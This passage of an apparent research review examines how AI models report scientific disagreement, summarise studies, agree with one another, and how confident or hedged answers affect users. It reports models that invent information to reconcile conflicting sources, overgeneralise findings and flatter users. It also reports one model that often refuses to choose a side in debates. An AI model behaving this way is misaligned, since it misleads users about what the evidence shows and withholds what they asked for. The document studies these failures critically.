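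| Apparent conflict | How does oxidised LDL cholesterol affect cytochrome c, a protein involved in cell death? | Cells release more of it in human artery muscle, but a type of white blood cell shows a weaker response | Which cells each finding applies to |
| Substantive conflict | How is the heart hormone ANP related to the kidney enzyme renin? | Some rat studies find that ANP stimulates renin, others that it inhibits it | That the studies disagree, and which have more weight |
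| Insufficient evidence | How does sodium affect the hormone prolactin? | The studies cover only the reverse, prolactin's effect on sodium | That these studies don't answer the question |

A dispute over values, such as whether the benefit of mammograms at 40 is worth the false alarms, fits none of the four. An AI system that tries to settle such a dispute by looking for a better study has misunderstood the question.

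### How reliable are the signals of disagreement?

Scientists sometimes signal a dispute with phrases such as "contrary to earlier reports" or "remains controversial". A program can search the literature for these phrases with little computation, but they are easy to misread. An author may use them about a laboratory method, or about a question that later trials answered. The search also misses disputes between camps that ignore each other's work.

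Opposite findings are a more direct sign that a question is contested. Zhang and colleagues used a database of relations extracted from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They picked pairs, such as a drug and a gene, for which at least two papers reported a positive relation and at least two a negative one. An AI agent then read the abstracts for each of 88,617 questions and labelled the evidence. It found a substantive conflict in only 10%. In 51% the study conditions explained the difference, in 37% the findings were compatible, and in 3% the findings did not answer the question.

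Even that 10% may be too high. Two human reviewers and an automatic filter checked 1,500 of the proposed substantive conflicts and kept 780, compared with 1,440 of 1,500 compatible cases. Some of the rejected conflicts were real, but the reviewers dropped them because neither side clearly had better evidence. The finished benchmark may therefore be missing the most evenly balanced disputes.

A count of web pages for and against a claim is even weaker evidence of expert opinion, because the majority view among pages may not match the majority view among experts. The collection that Wan and colleagues built from Google searches had 527 .com addresses and only 116 from governments and universities.

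### Do models report conflicts in the documents they read?

Wan and colleagues' benchmark, ConflictingQA, tested which side a model takes. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and the researchers collected web passages on both sides of 238 of them. They gave models one passage for each answer and required a yes or a no. The models, all from 2023, mostly followed the passage that matched the question more closely. A passage won more often if it opened with a line saying it was about the question, while adding scientific references made no difference or made it win less often.

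DebateQA, also from 2024, checks whether a response acknowledges that its question is debatable. It has 2,941 questions on which sources hold different views, according to *Consensus or Conflict?* by Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025). They object that such tests do not check whether a response shows which claims are in dispute. Someone who asks about the effects of aspartame, for instance, needs to know which effects researchers agree on and which they still debate.

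The NatConfQA benchmark checks each pair of answers for conflict. It has 677 questions, mostly about climate and health, with passages from Wikipedia or from abstracts of COVID-19 research. In 269 of them, at least two answers in the passages conflict. For example, if one source attributes 0.45°C of warming to greenhouse gases and another attributes 0.8°C, a good response gives both figures and says that they conflict.

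Without special instructions, eight models from 2024 and 2025 reported between 38% (GPT-4o) and 68% (o3) of the conflicting pairs. When the prompt told them to look for conflicts, GPT-4o reported 65% and o3 84%. The models could evidently detect many conflicts that they left out of their ordinary answers. The instruction helped least on questions where only some answers conflicted, raising the average from 46% to 53%.

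A reviewer also read 160 ordinary responses to the conflicting questions and found errors in half of them. In 42% of the faulty responses, the model gave one answer and left out the others. In 17% it blended the answers into something more general, for example by averaging numbers, and in 13% it invented information to reconcile them. All three errors make a contested matter look settled. Another 5% did not answer the question.

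### Can models tell a real scientific dispute from an apparent one?

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. They first asked eight models to classify the evidence. On average, the models recognised compatible evidence 81% of the time and insufficient evidence 77% of the time. They recognised only 48% of apparent conflicts, where differences in study conditions explain the disagreement, and 51% of substantive conflicts, where they don't. The models tended to understate the conflict, calling 30% of the apparent conflicts compatible and 35% of the substantive ones apparent. In the second case, a user would wrongly be told that the studies disagreed only because their conditions differed.

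Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash labelled 79% and 78% of all the questions correctly, compared with 50% for Gemma 3 27B. Medical training helped only a little. A version of Gemma adapted for medicine scored 57%, slightly below a general-purpose model a third of its size.

The models then had to answer the questions. For a substantive conflict, they were supposed to commit to the better-supported conclusion and list the opposing findings as limitations. Even when the researchers told the models which state the evidence was in and how to handle it, the models matched the reviewers' conclusion on only 4% to 34% of substantive conflicts. The four strongest models matched it more than 90% of the time on each of the other three states. In 69% of the failures on substantive conflicts, the model did not favour any conclusion, which Zhang and colleagues interpret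 as an entrenched bias toward hedging.

Whether such hedging is a fault depends on the question. If a randomised trial contradicts a preliminary study, a response that only lists both leaves out something the user needs. The reviewers also kept only conflicts where they judged one side clearly stronger, which supports the researchers' interpretation. But on ANP and renin, where rat studies have found conflicting results, "the studies disagree" seems a fair answer. Zhang and colleagues concede that other conclusions can have partial support in the most contentious cases.

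The two strongest models often failed for a different reason, committing to a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not chosen. This accounted for 42% of Gemini's failures and 29% of GPT's. Experts also weigh the same studies differently, so these answers are not clear-cut errors. Both models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, and they might do better with more.

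Pressing the models to commit helped little. Naming the state of the evidence and the rule for handling it raised the share of answers that made a justified choice on substantive conflicts from 6% to 17%, but agreement with the reviewers' conclusions rose by less than one percentage point. The models also more often gave reasons that the abstracts did not support or reversed their own conclusion when listing its limitations.

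### Settled questions that models treat as open

The same benchmarks give some evidence of the opposite error, false balance. While building NatConfQA, Nachshoni and colleagues found that even top models often reported conflicts where none existed, so they relied on human annotators instead. In the main test, between 14% and 20% of the conflicts that models reported were not in the passages. Telling models to look for conflicts also slightly lowered the quality of their answers to questions that had none.

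In Zhang and colleagues' test, the models mislabelled about 20% of the compatible evidence. If most of the questions people ask are settled, that error rate could produce more false warnings than real ones. Suppose users ask 100 questions, 90 settled and 10 in real dispute, and a system does as well as the average of the eight models. It would report some kind of conflict on 8 or 9 of the disputed questions. It would also mislabel about 18 of the settled ones, and if it presented all of those as disputes, about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

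The true figure would probably be lower. Some of the wrong labels were "insufficient evidence", which doesn't mean the same thing as "experts disagree". The compatible cases also came from a search for opposite findings, so they look more conflicted than most settled questions.

### Summaries that drop a study's limits

Readers need to know what each study examined to see that two studies apply to different cells or patients, but AI summaries often leave this out. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models wrote 4,300 of the summaries from abstracts in leading science and medical journals and 600 from full medical articles.

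The researchers coded a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of three features. The first was a statement about a whole category with no number or specific group, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second was the present tense, as when "the treatment was effective in this study" becomes "the treatment is effective". The third was a recommendation, as when "patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend this therapy".

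One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them but left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

The table shows how often conclusions were generalised in 100 medical abstracts and in summaries by four of the newer models. For the second column of figures, the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

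| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, though it lowered them for Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, as trying not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. They tried only three prompts, and a commentator in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought that a deeper study of prompts might have improved or clarified the results. A setting that makes a model's output less random cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

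The researchers also had summaries of the 100 full articles that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports this as "nearly five times as likely", but a ratio of odds overstates how much more often something happens. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised, the same ratio would put the AI figure at about 68%, a little over twice as high.

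Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far a summary departs from its source but did not judge whether the broader claims were true. A claim such as "The treatment is effective" may have good support from other trials. But someone who asks for a summary of one study cannot tell whether the broader claim comes from that study or from the model.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the results, though it did not repeat the summary test. Models in that study, including DeepSeek-V3.1, rated scientific conclusions more highly than both laypeople and scientists did. If models rate sweeping claims as more credible than people do, they may also be more likely to write them.

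### Debates that evidence alone cannot settle

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested nine models on public debates in the United States. They took 107 debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, and reworded each as a neutral choice between two positions. For each debate, a model chose a side 90 times without seeing any arguments, and then again with arguments from the website. Five models took the full test, and the other four took only the ten debates on which the first five had differed most.

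When models were given no arguments, at least 95% of their answers took the same side in 222 of the 575 combinations of model and debate (39%). Like Yadav's study of toxicity ratings, this shows that a model can answer consistently on a question that divides people. But the prompts required a choice, so the result doesn't show what the models would say to a user who simply asked about the topic.

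Claude Opus 4 was the only model that often refused to choose. It refused 83% of the time on gun control, 74% on reparations for slavery and 38% on legal abortion, while the other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. A refusal avoids an unqualified answer but doesn't tell the user what people disagree about. The model stopped refusing when the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Systems that search the web usually have arguments in their prompts, so such refusals may be rare in practice.

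One-sided arguments could change a model's position. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split at first on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time when given only arguments against it. Llama 3.1 405B always condemned the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when given only arguments against the law, but did so only 7% of the time when a single favourable argument was added.

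Such swings were not typical. Triedman and Shmatikov scored five models from 0 to 100 on how far arguments changed each model's majority position. The models scored between 5 and 7, while a model that completely reversed its position on every debate when it saw only opposing arguments would score at least 11. But users cannot tell on which topics a system's position is unstable. On those topics, the side it takes may depend on which pages its search returns.

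### Why agreement among models is not agreement among experts

A user who doubts one model's answer might ask several models and mistake their agreement for consensus on a contested question. On 21 of the 107 debates, including employer vaccine mandates and bans on school books, all five fully tested models took the same side at least 90% of the time. They agreed every time that AI is beneficial for society.

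A system has to check surveys, guidelines or research reviews to find out whether experts agree. Recent medical studies show that agreement among models can be a poor guide even to whether an answer is right.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer a set of medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers matched on 59% of the questions, and 13% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, the model was unanimous on 29% of questions and wrong on 79% of those.

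The researchers then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the question again. On three sets of questions, 14% to 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of the right ones. An answer that changes when challenged is therefore more likely to be wrong. However, most of the wrong answers did not change, so the fact that an answer stays the same is weak evidence that it is right.

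Some medical AI systems imitate a case conference, in which several "specialists" discuss a question before deciding. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tested what the discussion adds. Three copies of a model took different specialist roles, analysed a question separately and voted. Each then read a joint report on the three analyses and voted again.

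When the panel used the model Qwen3-32B to answer US medical licensing questions, it was unanimous on 81% of them before the discussion and 97% after it. Accuracy did not improve, with the final answers right 83% of the time, compared with 84% for a simple majority of the first votes. The panel was unanimously wrong on 8% of questions before the discussion and 15% after it.

Discussion produced agreement largely because dissenters adopted the majority's answer, whether or not their own was right. Across three models and two sets of questions, a lone dissenter switched 59% to 72% of the time when its answer was correct and 63% to 78% of the time when it was wrong. As a result, agreement after the discussion was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for the first votes.

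Nguyen and colleagues also tried a panel of three different models on 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions.

| Panel | Unanimous before discussion | Unanimous answers that were right | Unanimous after discussion | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-32B | 72% | 80% | 95% | 73% |
| Three different models | 40% | 86% | 79% | 74% |

Before the discussion, the mixed panel agreed less often than the three copies, but its answers were more reliable when it did agree. Afterwards, its unanimous answers were hardly more reliable than theirs. Most of the extra agreement came from the weakest model adopting the others' answers. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the first votes and using them to decide which answers a clinician should check.

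Both medical studies used openly available models of modest size on multiple-choice questions, so the best current systems would probably make fewer errors. But the errors of better models are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

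Agreement is most informative when people reach it separately. Doctors who trained in different places and treated different patients can share a mistake, but each has had some chance to discover it. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways, so they can all learn an error that is common in that text.

Shared errors limit what a vote among models can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about 14% where the vote was wrong.

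Forecasting gives a way to estimate how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and r is the correlation between any two of them, then averaging their forecasts is worth

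n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and a hundred such models would be worth only 1.3.

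## What do people conclude from an AI answer that sounds confident?

Chatbot users usually see one fluent answer with few hedges. They rarely see votes, repeated answers or token probabilities, so they have to judge the answer by how it sounds. They tend to overestimate how often such answers are right, especially when the answers are long.

A confident answer can affect people in three ways. Suppose a chatbot tells a 42-year-old woman, without qualification, to start having mammograms now. She may follow the advice and book one, she may feel surer than she did before she asked, and she may believe that doctors agree, because nothing in the answer suggested otherwise. Any of these can happen without the others. She could book the appointment despite her doubts, or feel certain while knowing that her own doctor would advise waiting.

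### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants, chosen at random, could also see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

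In experiment 1, participants asked the live model the questions, and it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments instead showed one of three recorded answers to each question, chosen at random. Participants had to ask for the advice except in experiment 5, where it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines. In experiments 3 to 5, some groups also earned $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

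| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
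| 5 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

"I don't know" responses fell most in experiment 2, from 44% to 3%. In experiments 3 to 5, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the groups with no money at stake.

People with access to AI attempted more questions and got fewer right. In experiment 4, with no money at stake, the average participant without AI got 1.7 of the six questions right and 2.4 wrong, and declined to answer 1.9. The average participant with AI got 0.6 right and 5.3 wrong, and declined to answer 0.1.

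Only experiment 3 measured how confident people felt, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 30 and got 28% of the questions right. People with AI had an average confidence of 76 and got 10% right. People without AI were about as confident as their results warranted, while people with AI were far too confident, though the comparison is loose because the scale did not ask for a probability.

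The payment rule works like a test that takes off one point for each wrong answer, so answering pays only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In experiment 4, average results under this rule work out to a loss of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. Money made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" responses, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

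### What questions chosen to defeat the AI can show

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the model would get wrong because, when advice is usually good, following it is sensible, and a fall in "I don't know" responses may only mean that people have found a useful tool. Participants with AI got fewer questions right than those without it, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

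Many participants probably just copied the AI's advice. Two of the 18 recorded answers would be marked correct under the researchers' rules, so someone who copied every answer would get about 11% right on average. Participants with AI scored close to that when no money was at stake.

The fall in accuracy, however, is weak evidence about AI advice in general, because the researchers chose the questions to produce it. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest one, about a character's car, but were often right on the others. If people had followed advice from those models just as readily, their scores might well have risen. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used tasks that were not chosen to make the AI fail. They found that a chat with an AI improved accuracy modestly, by 0.12 standard deviations,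 on problems with a correct answer.

Participants also never saw the model's name. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time has good reason to use its answer, even with 10 cents at stake. Their mistake is then overestimating the chatbot's accuracy. It is unknown whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely if the advice were usually right and they knew how often it failed.

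The experiments also can't show how much the confident tone contributed, because the researchers did not vary it. People might have adopted a hedged answer, or a stranger's answer, almost as often. Most of the recorded answers were flat statements with convincing details. One answer was that the character was "played by Monica Bellucci" and drove an Alfa Romeo, when the actress was Paola Cortellesi and the car was a Toyota. The researchers also counted tentative guesses such as "green?" as answers, so some participants who answered may have had doubts.

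Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way toward another person's advice. That comparison is also loose, because the film participants did not write down their own answer before they saw the AI's. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), as summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, offers closer support. Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI was right, and found that people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident.

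The model's three recorded answers to each of the six questions also differed from one another. When asked what pet a character has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, for example, it answered a monkey, a falcon and a dove on different occasions (the correct answer is a cat). Participants could not see this warning sign because each saw only one confident-sounding answer per question. The researchers may have picked the answers for variety, but a system that compared its own repeated answers would probably have found little agreement.

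### Does a more confident tone persuade more?

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of AI responses to test its effect. They had 304 people in the United States rate factual claims and matters of opinion on a scale from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100%. Participants rated each statement, read an AI response, and then rated it again. They could not choose 50%, so they always had to take a side.

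Each response expressed low, medium or high confidence and gave either more or less detail. Less confident responses used words such as "might" and "possibly", while more confident ones used words such as "clearly" and "proven". The more detailed responses included more facts, statistics and citations, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of citations.

Detailed AI responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also changed how likely people thought a claim was to be true, but were less likely to make them switch between judging it true and judging it false. For example, someone might go from thinking a claim is 30% likely to be true to 45% after reading a response that called it true. They would still think the claim is false, but be less sure. A study that recorded only true-or-false answers would not show this change.

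Some participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. They did so more often when the response sounded unsure. A hedge can therefore fail by making the answer harder to understand, as well as by reducing people's trust in it.

A small study at Aalborg University in Denmark also found that confidence can put people off. The university's *Do you trust the chatbot?* reports that the 24 participants rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the confident chatbot as their main source of information. But some grew suspicious when it seemed too sure, especially if it could not back up what it said. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one participant said.

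### Fluency, warmth and conversation

Other features of an answer, such as fluent language, can make it more credible without indicating how certain it is. *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, from Radboud University in the Netherlands, describes how communication scientists there compared fluent and curt chatbots, some of which gave false information. Users rated a fluent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, so fluency made up for the errors in that comparison. Users may still have valued accuracy, since they might have rated a chatbot that was both fluent and correct higher still.

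Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested conversational style on 477 people who thought they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry's 2026 report for Penn State University, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

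Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. According to Liao and Sundar, the conversational style made people less likely to rely on a common belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. That belief has little to do with whether a medical claim is true, but it seems to have made people more cautious.

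A human-like manner can also soften people's reactions to errors. *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) reports an online customer-service experiment in which invented answers reduced users' satisfaction less when the chatbot seemed more human. However, a customer can be satisfied with a conversation and still doubt what the chatbot said.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when its style was warm. But in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to accept its errors. Warmth, politeness and chattiness are different qualities, and researchers define each in their own way, so a developer can't assume that a colder chatbot would be safer.

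### What a verification button changed

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a chance to check the answer would make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence backed the answer, which some had to click to continue and others could click if they chose. The remaining participants had neither the icon nor the button.

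The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did. Some of them may already have had doubts, so the button may not have caused all of their scepticism. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone who had it needed to click.

Another limit of the experiment is that every answer was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A tool that made people doubt everything would have done just as well. To find out whether verification helps people tell true answers from false ones, researchers would need to include true answers and check whether people still trusted them. The experiment also mainly measured how credible people found the information, which shows whether they trusted it but not whether they relied on it.

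Outside an experiment, many people would not click at all. Yazan and colleagues found that users still relied on wrong answers even when given fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did, depending on their characteristics. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though they may also have been more careful in other ways. Because different models often make the same errors, a second AI is a weaker check than an independent source.

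### One-sided answers to contested questions

The film and health experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could identify mistaken beliefs. On a contested question, they can only measure whether people changed their views and in which direction.

Early experiments found that one-sided AI text can change opinions. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed participants advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice shifted participants' moral judgements, and they underestimated its influence on them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side leaned more toward that side, both in their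 text and in a later survey.

Jakesch and colleagues set up their assistant to take a side, so ordinary chatbots may have less influence. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues. Standard models did not change people's attitudes, but models designed to flatter or challenge the user sometimes did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment covered a much wider range of decisions. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten tasks from a set of 30, which included supporting a public policy, dividing money with another person and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic (more agreeable and flattering).

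The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, so two people who leaned in opposite directions got different sets of arguments on the same issue. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected this to push people's views further apart.

People with opposite leanings ended up closer together after chatting with the AI, by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread in choices. The effect was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and only one task showed an effect in the opposite direction. The effect on moral decisions did not differ significantly from the effect on other decisions. The more sycophantic AI brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chat.

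Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned something from the AI and allowed for its flattery. People moved closer together when the AI raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. Frequent AI users, who should know better what to expect, converged more than other users, which also fits this explanation. If it is right, a slanted answer does less harm when it contains some of the other side's case and the reader knows it is slanted.

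People who chatted with the ordinary AI also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, whether or not the task had a correct answer. On a question of values, this added confidence can be justified. For example, a woman who learns how common false alarms are and decides she can live with them has good reason to feel surer. In the film experiments, however, people felt surer because of false information.

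### Do people conclude that experts agree?

The experiments measured different parts of what a confident answer does to people.

| Experiment | Adopting the answer | Feeling surer |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Inferred from how many questions people attempted and got right | Measured in one of five experiments |
| Wu and colleagues | Measured as a change of side | Measured as movement along the scale |
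| Liao and Sundar | Inferred from credibility ratings | Inferred from credibility ratings |
| Yazan and colleagues | Measured as agreement with wrong answers | Not among the main findings |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Measured as the gap between final choices | Measured after the decision |

None of these findings shows what people believed about experts. A confident answer may plausibly make a contested question look settled, but that is an inference. The loss of "I don't know" responses is weak evidence for it, because the film questions had right answers that experts weren't disputing. Failing to check an answer is ambiguous evidence too, since people skip checks when they are busy as well as when they think the question is settled.

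Greater certainty doesn't show that people think experts agree, either. Someone can become surer that a policy is fair while knowing that economists disagree about it. When people with opposite leanings move closer together, each may have learned that the other side has a case, which would make the issue seem less settled.

Researchers could ask people directly how much they think experts disagree, as Beebe and colleagues did about climate scientists. They could ask a similar question about breast screening before and after people read an AI answer. Some people would read only "start at 40", and others would read the same advice with a sentence saying that expert bodies differ.

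Such a question would also detect an effect that the usual measures miss. A woman might read "start at 40", decide to wait, and believe that she is going against medical opinion. A study of whether people adopt the answer would count her as unaffected, although the answer misled her about what doctors think.

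## Does telling people how confident the AI is change what they believe and do?

If people overestimate answers that sound sure, developers could have AI systems show how uncertain an answer is. Researchers have tried this with hedges, percentages, labels and coloured highlighting. These displays usually change how people rate an answer, though often only slightly, and some also change what people do. Whether users make better decisions depends on how often the warnings appear on wrong answers and whether users can find a better answer elsewhere.

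### What people can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an AI answer from its explanation. In the first experiments, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The models got only 50% to 63% right because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of.

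The models' internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants saw the models' explanations but not this confidence, and their own estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The explanations therefore did not convey the models' information about which answers to doubt. Participants' estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence and were mostly too high on the exam questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better.

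In the second set of experiments, another 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had about 115 words, the short ones 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Each step up in stated confidence or in length raised people's estimates, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

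Steyvers and colleagues showed participants each wording on answers of every confidence level. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, they kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the usual explanations. This is a simulation, since nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. People who used one might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

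Wording that matched the model's confidence gave participants more accurate beliefs, but in the multiple-choice experiments it did not make their own answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful but has no better information can only guess.

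### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource to answer. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

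One of the AI groups saw answers with no hedges. For the other two, half the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | | | | |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
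| Right overall | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| **Ratings from 1 to 5** | | | | |
| Confidence in the AI's answers | n/a | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI | n/a | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy | n/a | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more answers right than people who saw no hedges. They did better because they overrelied on the AI less, but when the AI was wrong, they still did worse than people without AI. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The two kinds of hedge also did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results are only weak evidence that first-person hedges change behaviour more.

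First-person hedges lowered people's ratings of how willing they were to use the system but hardly changed their ratings of how trustworthy it was, so one question about trust is not enough to measure both.

Hedges placed at random improved accuracy because the AI was right only half the time, while people working without it were right 74% of the time. Anything that made participants set the AI's answer aside and search for themselves would probably have raised their scores. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could lower accuracy.

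Kim and colleagues also asked the participants who had seen hedges why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. In the impersonal group, 52% mentioned conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, and 7% mentioned limitations of the AI itself. In the first-person group, the figures were 41% and 21%. A few people thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to appear more human, which would give them little reason to check the answer.

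The wording of a hedge therefore matters when experts disagree. If a chatbot tells a 42-year-old woman "I'm not sure whether you should start mammograms", she may think it lacks a fact her doctor would know. She is more likely to take "It's not clear" as a comment on the evidence, but it doesn't tell her who disagrees or why. On a settled question, the same phrase could suggest a dispute that doesn't exist.

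### Highlighting the doubtful parts

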